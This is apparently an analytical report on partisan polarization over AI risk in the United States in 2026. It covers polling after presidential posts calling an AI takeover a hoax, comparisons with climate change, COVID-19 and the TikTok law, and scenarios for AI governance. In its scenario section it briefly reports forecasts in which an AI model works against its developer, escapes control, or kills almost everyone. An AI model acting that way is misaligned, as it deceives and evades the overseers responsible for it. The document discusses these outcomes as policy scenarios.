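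The president's posts do not explain the whole shift. The comparison covers about three years, which include the rapid spread of chatbots and Trump's return to office. In 2025, YouGov found that the share of all Americans with this fear had grown since March of that year, so part of the increase came at least a year before the posts. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending humanity, without naming AI, and found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned. That question is too different to add to the series, but the result suggests that Democrats may now worry more than Republicans about technological disasters in general.

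Conservatives' concern barely changed in the table, so it doesn't show them abandoning an earlier fear. Nearly all the change was among liberals. Signals from Republican leaders over several years may have kept conservatives from becoming more afraid as AI improved. Or liberals may have become more afraid because they came to associate AI with Trump and the executives around him. Both explanations fit the same numbers. Ideology also isn't quite the same as party, since the table leaves out moderates, who are common in both parties.

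The wording of the poll question is another difficulty. YouGov asks how concerned people are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race. A commenter on the forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argues that this is ambiguous, because some people may answer according to how likely they think extinction is and others according to how terrible it would be. Trump's posts were about likelihood. A Republican who was persuaded that extinction was a fantasy might still call the possibility very concerning, and the poll would not show the change.

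### The two weeks before the accord

Reuters and Ipsos, which had asked since March whether AI was having a negative impact on society, came closest to a well-timed test. The share who said it was having one was 36% in August and 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults on September 17–20, the highest so far. Lange doesn't report the change by party, but the total still puts some limit on how far Republicans can have moved.

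If Republicans were 35% of the sample and the posts cut the share among them by 15 points, as in the experiment, that alone would have lowered the total by about 5 points. For the total to rise by 3 points instead, the share among everyone else would have had to rise by about 13 points in a month. The 3-point rise could be chance, but even if the true total was unchanged, the share among everyone else would have had to rise by about 8 points. Either is possible in a month of such alarming news, but it is more likely that the posts had a smaller effect on Republicans, or none.

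In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Even if all of the 13% were Republicans, they would have been only about 37% of the party's voters in a sample like this. The president's argument about China hadn't persuaded many people either, since 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

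Trump was also a weaker messenger than in 2017. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) shows his approval among Republicans falling from 86% in January to 73% in the September 17–20 poll, as they grew less satisfied with his handling of the economy and the cost of living. In Barber and Pope's experiment, Republicans who approved of Trump were more likely to follow him, so a less popular Trump should persuade fewer people. Many Republicans had already declined to follow him on at least one other new subject that summer. Hardly anyone can have had an opinion about Lake Ontario's name before he ordered it changed to Lake America, yet 43% of Republicans opposed the change and 33% supported it.

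### What Republicans wanted in October

Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters again from September 30 to October 5. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, a gap of 19 points.

*美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, summarizes other results from the poll by party. A third of Republicans thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, compared with 57% of all voters. Sixty-nine percent of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans supported limits on data center construction. Among all voters, 62% feared AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

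One-third is a large share of Republicans to fault their own president's administration a month before an election. But most didn't, even though 61% wanted stricter rules, so at least some must have wanted more regulation without blaming Trump for the lack of it. That is roughly what one would expect of people who like a leader but haven't adopted his position.

Trump's posts may have had little effect on support for rules partly because they mainly ridiculed the idea of an AI takeover. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, said the university's September poll showed people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A Republican could agree with Trump about a takeover and still want protection from people who misuse AI.

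By November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These figures don't show how Republicans split, but they give little sign that the accord had won over the wider public.

### Trends that aren't there

With so many polls available, it is easy to assemble a trend in which Republicans moved away from the president's view or one in which they moved toward it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Reuters and Ipsos found 61% in favor of stricter regulation in early October, and in the USC survey later that month, 68% said there was too little regulation. Read as a trend, these results would suggest that Republicans increasingly disagreed with the president. But 54% of Republicans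 opposed a nearby data center in the summer and only 43% supported limits on building them in October, which would suggest that they increasingly agreed with him.

Neither trend shows that opinion changed. The first combines three questions from three pollsters, one of which surveyed only registered voters. The second also compares different questions, since a person might not want a data center next door but see no reason to limit construction elsewhere. Differences in wording alone could produce changes of this size. A week after the posts, YouGov found that only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, but without an August result for the same question, we can't tell whether that was a drop.

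The short life of the hoax message causes a separate problem.

| Date in 2026 | Signal from the White House | Polls under way |
|---|---|---|
| September 14 | AI takeover is a hoax | |
| September 17–21 | | Reuters/Ipsos; YouGov |
| September 29 | Companies sign a safety accord | |
| September 30–October 5 | SI Force announced on October 4 | Reuters/Ipsos |
| Early December | Auditors required by December 31 | |

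Only the polls taken between September 14 and 29 measured opinion while the president's message was purely dismissive. Republicans who told Reuters and Ipsos in October that they wanted stricter rules may have ignored Trump's posts, never heard of them, or concluded from the accord that he now took safety seriously. The same ambiguity applies to AP-NORC's October poll, reported by Scripps News, in which majorities of both parties thought AI was developing too fast.

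Cues usually work through repetition, and Republican candidates, local officials and broadcasters had little time to repeat this one in two weeks. The weak response in September is therefore only modest evidence about what would happen if a president called AI risk a hoax for several years and the rest of the party joined in.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center is well placed to run a better test. It asked the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026, both before the posts, and split the answers by party, so it can check whether the parties were already moving apart. A third survey repeating the questions would show whether Republicans have since moved differently from Democrats, though by now it would measure the combined effect of the posts, the accord and the election.

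## How did climate change and COVID-19 become partisan, and does AI resemble them?

Climate change took more than a decade to divide American voters by party, while COVID-19 divided them within about two months of reaching the country. In both cases, leaders of the two parties disagreed in public before most voters had firm opinions. AI in 2026 looks somewhat like climate change in the late 1990s, when most people in both parties still supported limits on pollution. But the AI industry gives money to both parties, and politicians from both have warned about AI.

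### Climate change: a gap that grew for 30 years

Environmental protection used to have support in both parties. Dunlap notes in *Climate-Change Views* that Richard Nixon, a Republican, worked with a Democratic Congress to pass several of the country's main environmental laws. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democratic voters were typically only about 10 points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on the environment.

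In 1997, Gallup first asked Americans when the effects of global warming would begin. The table shows the share who said the effects had already begun.

| Effects have already begun | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 48% | +4 points |
| 2001 | 54% | 61% | 49% | +12 points |
| 2007 | 59% | 70% | 46% | +24 points |
| 2010 | 50% | 70% | 29% | +41 points |
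| 2016 | 59% | 75% | 41% | +34 points |
| 2026 | 61% | 82% | 28% | +54 points |

(The figures up to 2016 come from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and those for 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. Dunlap's earlier article gives 46% for Democrats and 47% for Republicans in 1997, so the parties were about level either way.)

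The total was almost the same in 2026 as in 2007, but the party gap had more than doubled. The two parties also moved at different times. Between 1997 and 2007, the Democratic share rose by 18 points while the Republican share fell by only 2. The Republican share then dropped by 17 points in three years.

The gap on policy is just as wide. In a March 2026 Pew poll described in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked the question.

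Democrats and Republicans differ in age, income, religion and much else, which might explain some of their divide on climate change. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) adjusted for such differences in yearly Gallup surveys from 2001 to 2010. The link between party and opinion still grew stronger over the decade on all four questions studied.

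The partisan gap was wider among college graduates, of whom 79% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans said warming had begun. Among people without a degree, the figures were 59% and 40%. Graduates probably know more about climate science, but they also know more about what their party's leaders say.

### Kyoto, the oil companies and Al Gore

Voters began to divide over climate change around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the December 1997 treaty in which wealthy countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. That fall, President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore called for action on warming, while many prominent Republicans expressed doubts. *American Opinion on Global Warming*, by the psychologists Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook in Resources, compares a survey of 688 adults from just before this debate with one of 725 from just after.

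The share of Americans who thought the world had been warming hardly changed, at 77% before and 79% after. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 17. Strong partisans were only a fraction of each sample, so chance could explain part of this change. Still, the gap widened by 7 to 13 points on all four questions the article reports.

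The party gap on whether global warming was happening grew most among people who said they knew little about it, from 1 point to 20. Among people who said they knew more, it grew from 9 points to 11. But in the Gallup surveys of the following decade, people who said they understood the issue very well were the most divided. Perhaps leaders first influenced voters who had no opinion, and attentive voters later learned to defend their party's position in detail.

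Republican leaders had reasons to oppose the treaty apart from the science. According to McCright and Dunlap, conservatives saw binding limits on emissions as a threat to economic growth, free markets and national sovereignty. The parties in Congress had also been moving apart on environmental votes generally, especially after Republicans won the House in 1994. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared global warming with other environmental problems in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, and found similar patterns of division. Climate change was therefore partly what Carmines and Stimson call an "organic extension" of an older party dispute.

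Oil and coal companies had a lot of money at stake. They and conservative foundations supported think tanks that questioned the evidence for human-caused warming and promoted the few scientists who shared their doubts. Journalists who wanted to report both sides often gave these scientists more attention than their numbers justified. Dunlap and Brulle (2020), in *Sources and Amplifiers of Climate Change Denial*, describe this effort to create doubt as one of several industry tactics, along with lobbying and political donations.

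But industry money can't be the whole explanation. After Kyoto, many fossil fuel companies, though not ExxonMobil, stopped attacking climate science and began advertising their environmental efforts. This angered conservative activists, who kept attacking the science without them. By 2007 more corporations accepted that emissions had to be limited, but the party gap kept growing.

Al Gore made climate change look like a Democratic cause. He ran for president in 2000 against George W. Bush, who questioned the evidence for warming. Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula argue that messages from leading Democrats caused a backlash among Republicans. They combined nearly 200 polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that climate skepticism rose and fell with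 what party leaders, especially Democratic ones, said. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether the messages caused the skepticism.

It is hard to separate this backlash from the campaign by industry and conservative groups, because Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when its opponents campaign hardest. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* includes both Merkley and Stecula's case against liberal leaders and the argument that a confident performer with a good story will always persuade more people than a nervous, careful scientist, and both could be true.

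Republicans nominated John McCain for president in 2008, and he had proposed legislation to cut emissions, but this didn't reverse the trend. Dunlap asked that spring whether Republican voters would move toward his position. McCain lost, and Democrats then tried to pass a climate law while controlling both Congress and the presidency. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, fought it. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010. Concern about the recession may have contributed, since the share of Democrats who thought so also fell, though only from 76% to 70%.

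### COVID-19: divided by March 2020

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults taken on March 20–23, 2020, a week after President Trump declared a national emergency. It adjusts the party gaps for age, income, education, place of residence and other characteristics.

| In response to COVID-19 | All adults | Adjusted party gap |
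|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more often | 85% | +9 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | +12 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | +17 points |
| Looked for information | 55% | +19 points |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | +12 points |
| Visited a doctor | 5% | About 0 |

Almost no American had heard of this virus before January 2020, so the gap must have opened within weeks, though a single survey can't show it opening. Since January, Trump had been comparing the virus to seasonal flu and saying it was under control, while Democratic leaders emphasized the danger to health.

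Neither the number of local cases and deaths nor watching conservative news explained the gap. A statistical procedure for finding the best predictors of 38 answers selected being a Democrat for 31 of them. The next most common predictor, having only a high school education, was selected for 17. Some people may have exaggerated their caution, or their lack of it, to show their side, but studies of people's actual movements also found party differences.

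Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of some COVID-19 measures, but not all. They were more supportive of restricting international travel, and the parties agreed about restricting travel within the country. Democrats were more supportive of paid sick leave and of public money for tests and treatment. To some extent, people in each party favored the kinds of policies their party already liked.

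The gap also probably depended on who was president. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when Barack Obama, a Democrat, was in office, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. Gadarian and colleagues therefore doubt that the COVID-19 gap reflects a permanent difference in how the parties react to disease.

*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) found that the partisan gap over COVID-19 didn't close between April 2020 and February 2021 as deaths mounted, even among people at higher risk of dying. It used smartphone locations and 13,334 survey responses from that period.

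### The TikTok law: two parties against a Chinese owner

In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. *House overwhelmingly votes to ban TikTok if its Chinese owner doesn't sell* (Freking, 2024) reports that lawmakers considered ByteDance's ownership of the app a threat to national security.

| Vote in 2024 | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Party gap |
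|---|---|---|---|
| House, March: the TikTok bill alone | 155 of 205 (76%) | 197 of 212 (93%) | −17 points |
| Senate, April: foreign aid package with the TikTok measure | 48 of 51 (94%) | 31 of 46 (67%) | +27 points |

The House figures are from *TikTok Bill Passes in House With Bipartisan Support* (Aschieris, 2024), and the Senate figures are from CNN's *How each US senator voted on the $95 billion foreign aid package* (2024). The Democratic column for the Senate includes three independents. The House vote is the better evidence because the Senate was voting on $95 billion in foreign aid at the same time. House leaders had attached the TikTok bill to that package to speed the measure's passage (Dennis and Barinka, 2024, *Congress puts TikTok divest-or-ban bill on fast track*).

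Several things held the coalition together. The bill's sponsors were the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, so neither party could treat it as the other's idea. News From The States' *U.S. House votes to ban TikTok unless it is sold* (2024) describes a committee vote on the bill as unanimous. The full House then passed it eight days after its introduction, which left opponents little time to organize.

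The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Marco Rubio, then endorsed the TikTok bill together, saying in a joint statement that they were "united in our concern about the national security threat" (Good Morning America, *House passes bill that would ban TikTok*). The law's main target was also a foreign company, and few politicians in either party wanted to be seen protecting it from a sale.

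The bill had opponents in both parties, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. Axelrod (2024) writes in *Ban TikTok?* that the debate blurred ideological lines. Trump also opposed the bill, and a Fox News headline described House Republicans as defying him. His statement was not enough to split the parties when leaders in Congress had already agreed.

The public was less enthusiastic than Congress about banning TikTok. Net Influencer reports that between March 2023 and summer 2024, support for a ban fell from 60% to 42% among Republicans and from 43% to 24% among Democrats. In 2025, Pew Research Center found support at 39% among Republicans and 30% among Democrats. Opinion in both parties had moved away from the policy Congress chose. Cooperation between party leaders can keep an issue from becoming partisan without making the policy popular.

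### What was different about TikTok?

This table compares the three cases, and AI, on four conditions that might make an issue partisan.

| | Climate change | COVID-19 | TikTok law | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties' leaders took opposite sides early | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| The remedy threatened one party's allies | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| The harm was easy to see | No | Yes | No | Partly |
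| The people giving warnings seemed to belong to one party | Yes | Partly | No | Not yet |

Disagreement between party leaders is the only condition that clearly fits all three outcomes. This is to be expected, since an issue on which party leaders disagree is already partisan in Congress. But their disagreement also helps explain why voters divided later.

Three hand-picked cases can't show how often new issues become partisan. Climate change and COVID-19 are famous partly because they divided the country, and Carmines and Stimson argue that most issues never do. A proper estimate would start with a list of new issues drawn up before anyone knew which would become partisan.

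Three cases also can't prove which condition matters. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each case, a given condition would match the outcomes (two issues that became partisan and one that didn't) one time in eight. With four conditions, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one matched by luck. The comparison can suggest what to watch in AI politics, but it doesn't give a probability that AI will become partisan.

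### How AI compares

The parties' leaders are much less divided on AI than they were on climate change. McCright and Dunlap cite a 2007 *National Journal* poll of 72 members of Congress, in which 95% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans agreed it had been proved that humans were warming the Earth. Trump's "hoax" message about AI lasted only two weeks, and several Republicans in Congress contradicted it. By contrast, Trump had played down COVID-19 for about two months before the March 2020 survey.

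**Allies.** Limits on emissions threatened coal and oil companies, which were closer to Republicans. AI companies are less tied to one party, and their super PACs have supported candidates from both parties. Some AI company leaders have also asked for government oversight. This makes it harder for Republicans to present AI rules as an attack on business.

But the climate case shows that this protection is limited. Many oil companies softened their position after Kyoto, but Republican voters didn't follow. Some Republicans already see the AI executives' requests as attempts to make money or keep out competitors. Trump also presents data centers as one of his economic achievements, so strict AI rules could look like an attack on his record even if AI companies accepted them.

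Climate change, COVID-19 and the TikTok law give little support for the idea that a serious AI disaster would unite the parties. COVID-19 was by far the most visible danger of the three and divided the country fastest, while the TikTok law passed mainly because of what China might do. Dunlap and colleagues review studies of whether living through extreme weather changes people's views on climate change. Some found a small increase in concern, others a small decrease, and others no effect.

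After an AI disaster, the parties could agree that it was terrible and still disagree about whether to blame the company, a foreign government or the president. Local opposition to data centers is a more hopeful example. People can see the buildings and their own electricity bills, and members of both parties object to the data centers.

No politician is identified with AI safety the way Al Gore, a Democrat, was with climate change. AI's best-known critics include company executives, researchers, Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Democrats such as Richard Blumenthal. Hawley and Blumenthal have formed a bipartisan partnership like the one behind the TikTok bill, but they haven't been able to get a vote on their AI legislation.

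This could change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress and its committees. They will choose hearing topics and appear more often in news about AI. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change, hearing even an accurate warning mostly from Democrats could make Republicans more skeptical. Democratic chairs could reduce this risk by giving Republicans a prominent role in hearings and bills.

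### Will AI follow climate change?

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found that the parties in state legislatures had more trouble cooperating on AI once they turned to binding rules, which is one argument that AI will become partisan too. Much the same happened with climate change when the Kyoto Protocol turned a scientific concern into a proposal to limit emissions. Trump encouraged the comparison by listing AI warnings alongside climate change as hoaxes.

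YouGov's polls on human extinction also resemble the early climate figures. In both cases, the gap opened because the left became more worried while the right barely changed. The questions are different, though, and the AI shift took three years instead of ten.

Majorities of both parties now want stricter AI regulation, but that isn't much reassurance that AI will stay nonpartisan either. In the survey just after Kyoto, 93% of strong Democrats and 80% of strong Republicans wanted the government to limit air pollution by businesses. Voters can agree on a general aim for years while their leaders divide over the laws needed to achieve it.

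However, Republicans such as Sean Spicer and Nathaniel Moran want their party to compete for voters by offering its own AI safeguards. If both parties competed this way, AI could remain more like crime, an issue on which they share a goal, than like climate change. Republicans have also traditionally distrusted technology companies more than oil companies.

Concern about China could make AI policy either more or less partisan. It helped keep both parties behind the TikTok law because the law would weaken a Chinese company. Rules that slow American AI companies, such as mandatory audits, raise the fear that they would help China. Limits on selling advanced chips to China are more like the TikTok law, so they should be easier for both parties to support than audits.

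How much leaders can change opinion also varies by subject. Tesler (2017) found in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* that conservatives who followed the news more were more skeptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. AI is probably closer to climate change, because few Americans have religious or lifelong beliefs about AI.

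A Democratic president would be an important test, but the earlier cases suggest two different results. Under Obama, Republicans became more worried than Democrats about Ebola and less convinced that the climate was warming. One plausible reason is that the main proposal on climate change was a large regulatory program that most Republicans opposed. If a Democratic president proposed something similar for AI, Republicans might start to doubt the danger. If the debate were instead about whether the president was too lenient with AI companies or with China, Republicans might again become the more worried party, as they were in 2021.

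## How would AI outcomes differ between a polarized and a bipartisan United States?

Agreement between the parties would make an AI law easier to pass and harder to repeal, and would make American promises to other countries more believable. It wouldn't guarantee safety, because the parties could agree to race ahead with AI development or to adopt rules too weak to matter. Most AI scenarios don't address how agreement or division between the parties would change the outcome.

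### What published scenarios assume

Scenario writers usually distinguish possible futures by one or two uncertainties, called scenario axes. For AI, the usual axes are how quickly the technology improves and who ends up controlling it. Scenario writers rarely use whether Democrats and Republicans agree about AI as an axis.

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four coauthors in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research. In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest model may be working against it, and a fifth of Americans come to see AI as the country's most important problem. Many legislators make stopping AI their top priority,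 "especially those in the opposition party".

That phrase is the closest the main story comes to party conflict. Congress issues subpoenas, but a committee of company executives and government officials decides what to do, and the scenario's two endings depend on its decision. If the committee presses on, AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and Congress passes little more than payments for displaced workers. By the 2028 election, every candidate promises some mix of beating China and staying safe.

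AI 2027 therefore predicts that both parties' candidates will move toward what worried voters want. It also describes the executive branch as "basically the only actor that can stop" OpenBrain. This makes sense if the dangerous period lasts a few months, because Congress seldom acts that fast. If the period lasts several years, or if Congress has passed laws beforehand, agreement between the parties matters much more.

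AI Futures Project's later updates haven't filled this gap. About half of its posts between December 2025 and October 2026 were forecasts of AI progress or discussions of earlier forecasts. It turned to domestic policy in August 2026 with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for controlling when American companies develop AI above a given level of capability.

Its second big scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and is a recommendation, not a forecast. Congress passes a minor transparency law in 2027, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans:

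- Plan D: race to superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything)
- Plan C: slow down by a few months, but stay ahead of China
- Plan B: slow down and also hold China back, with export controls or even sabotage
- Plan A: make a deal with China to slow down together, with inspections
- Plan S: shut development down

The scenario doesn't assign these plans to particular parties. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that it leaves the election winner ambiguous and that whoever wins carries out the plan they campaigned on. By then he had raised his odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut those for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He also regretted that, in the scenario, almost nothing important happens inside the United States before the deal with China.

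Critics noticed that the scenario leaves out politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that its president quickly reorganizes a whole industry, although Congress controls spending, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes one reaction that "the politics feel quite naive". The criticism is a little unfair because the scenario deliberately assumes good decisions, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group knew it faced a gridlocked Congress. Leaving the parties out may also be tactful, since a story with a Democratic hero would lose many Republican readers.

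Other scenario sets use different axes. The two futures in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) differ in whether the United States keeps its lead over China. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* describes the choice as either locking in an American advantage in computing power or letting authoritarian governments set the rules. *The future of AI*, by the European research group Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios that range from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. The group says they differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated power becomes.

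Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) expects anti-AI candidates to emerge in both parties. So the few scenarios that deal with party politics mostly have Democrats and Republicans turning against AI together. None describes a future in which one party embraces AI safety and the other rejects it, as happened with climate change.

### If both parties support binding rules

If most Democrats and most Republicans in Congress voted to require audits of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, the bill could overcome a filibuster. A later Congress would probably leave the law in place because many of its members would have voted for it.

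Republicans and Democrats wouldn't need the same reasons to support the same AI law. *AI Transparency* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that AI developers should have to publish their evaluation results and critical security incidents. Much of its concern is that technology companies have suppressed conservative views. A Democrat who worries about losing control of AI could vote for the same requirement.

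Bipartisan laws require compromise, and the weaknesses this creates can be hard to see in the text. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of an attack serious enough to report. It finds a similar weakness in a proposed AI framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate each frontier model before release. Both parties could vote for the framework and call it binding, even though the agency couldn't block a release and a company could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

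Executive orders would matter less than they do now. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that Joe Biden and Trump both relied mainly on orders and guidance that can change with each election. A president who disliked the new law could still understaff its agency but couldn't cancel the companies' legal duties.

A bipartisan federal law would probably override some state rules, because many Republicans want a single national standard in exchange for their votes. If the federal law were weaker than California's rules, it could leave people with less protection than before.

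After a serious incident, the company would already have to report what happened, and an official would already have the power to act. The parties would still argue about blame and whether to strengthen the existing system, but that is easier than creating one during a crisis.

An international agreement would also be most believable in this world. Kokotajlo now thinks a deal with China is more likely if the United States has already begun to regulate its own companies. Other governments could see the rules working and guess that the next president would keep them. But most Republicans in the May Fox News poll wanted the country to set AI rules independently, so the party might support domestic rules and still reject a treaty.

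### If both parties want to race ahead

The parties could be just as united behind building AI as fast as possible. Supporters don't consider this reckless. Anthropic, which favors safety rules, also considers it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. A lead can also make it easier to be cautious. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain stops to fix its models and loses its lead, but regains it because the president has given it most of its American rivals' computing power.

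In this world Congress would pay for power plants and chip factories, speed up permits for data centers, and tighten limits on selling chips to China. It would probably also stop states from regulating frontier AI without putting much in place of their laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state frontier rules, but the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 shows that Congress was far from agreeing to block them, at least in public. Executive orders would push agencies and the military to adopt AI quickly. These orders would last because the next president would also want fast adoption.

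The response to an incident would depend on who seemed to have caused it. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal a model, the White House tightens security at OpenBrain and authorizes cyberattacks on its Chinese rival, and the race intensifies. If an American model escaped its developer's control, officials might treat it as a security lapse at one company. In both cases, slowing AI development would look like losing the race to China.

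Some American promises would still be credible. Allies could count on the United States to keep restricting chip exports whichever party won, but China would have little reason to believe an American offer to slow AI development together.

Near-unanimity has led Congress into serious mistakes before. In August 1964, it authorized military force in Vietnam by 416–0 in the House and 88–2 in the Senate. When both parties support a policy, neither gains much by looking for its flaws. In AI 2027, the opposition party especially wants to stop OpenBrain once the scandal breaks. If both parties supported racing to build AI, there would be no opposition party on the issue.

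### If one party wants rules and the other opposes them

In the simplest version of a polarized United States, Democrats support AI safety legislation and Republicans oppose it, though the reverse is possible, since Republicans were the more worried party in 2021. Democrats could pass a strong law only if they held the House and the presidency and either won 60 Senate seats or weakened the filibuster, and even then the law might not survive.

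Laws passed by one party don't always survive once the other takes power. The Affordable Care Act passed in 2010 without a Republican vote, and a Republican attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate in 2017. By then it had given millions of people insurance they didn't want to lose. The Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy, passed in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and in 2025 Republicans ended many of its tax credits early. AI safety rules might be easier to repeal than the health law, because nobody can point to a disaster they prevented.

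In a polarized United States, presidents would govern AI by executive order when Congress passed no laws, and they would undo each other's work. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. A company planning several years ahead might do only what it expected presidents of both parties to require.

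State laws would then matter more than in any other scenario. If California and New York kept strict rules, companies might follow them everywhere, and the party that favored rules would get some of what it wanted without Congress. The other party would have a strong reason to sue those states or override their laws whenever it could.

After an AI incident, each party would probably have its own account of what went wrong, as with COVID-19. But a president whose party opposes rules could still act. Trump hosted a safety accord 15 days after calling an AI takeover a hoax. Such a president might also face less resistance from the party's voters than a president they distrusted.

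A treaty would be nearly impossible in a polarized United States. A president could sign an agreement without the Senate, but a later president could withdraw from it. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement, Trump left, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. China would have to assume that any American slowdown might end at the next election.

Plan A could partly make up for this by equipping its new data centers with kill switches that both the United States and China could use. As a backup, the Americans would build their new data centers in Mongolia and the Chinese would build theirs in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. If a new president abandoned the deal, both countries could lose the computing power they had added under it. That would make the deal less dependent on who wins the next election, but also harder to sell to voters.

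### If the parties agree in principle but pass nothing

In the fourth world, politicians of both parties say AI needs guardrails and then don't vote on any. Party leaders may fear dividing their own members, or each party may not want the other to get the credit. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms by supporting the June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. House Republican leaders were skeptical of the draft.

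In a polarized United States, the White House would fill the gap left by Congress with executive orders and voluntary agreements. These can be strict and arrive quickly, but they depend on the president's continued interest. State laws would survive by default and would be the only laws binding frontier developers, though federal lawsuits could leave the future of those laws in doubt.

A serious incident could change this world the fastest, because neither party would have committed itself to opposing rules. Chorev and Predd (2025) recall in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks, with a 98–1 vote in the Senate. Congress might pass an AI law just as quickly, with as little time to consider its contents.

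Building the government's ability to regulate AI well later would help, and *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends doing so while avoiding overregulation for now. Parties that can't agree on rules might still agree to pay for experts. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the government's AI standards center and let it pay technical staff above the normal federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office.

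The same is true of diplomacy. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue between Washington and Beijing to draft shared guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. That work doesn't need a law. But a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and neither Chinese nor American officials could tell from friendly speeches whether it would get them.

### An example with invented numbers

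Whether agreement is worth a weaker law depends partly on how likely a lasting law is without agreement. Suppose that in a polarized country, the party that favors rules has a 0.3 chance of gaining enough power to pass them and, if it does, a 0.6 chance of passing them. If the law then has a 0.5 chance of surviving the next change of government, the chance of a lasting law is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09.

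Suppose a law in a bipartisan country has a 0.4 chance of passing and then a 0.9 chance of surviving. The chance that it does both is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, four times the polarized country's 0.09. But the bipartisan law is a compromise, so it may be weaker than the law one party would write alone. If it is half as strong, the bipartisan country still does better, with 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 against 0.09. If it is less than a quarter as strong, the polarized country does better on this measure.

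The answer is sensitive to what the measure leaves out.

| Invented example | Polarized score | Bipartisan score at full strength | Strength the bipartisan law needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lasting laws count | 0.09 | 0.36 | 25% |
| Laws count even if later repealed | 0.18 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Lasting laws count, and harmful ones count against | 0.045 | 0.225 | 50% |

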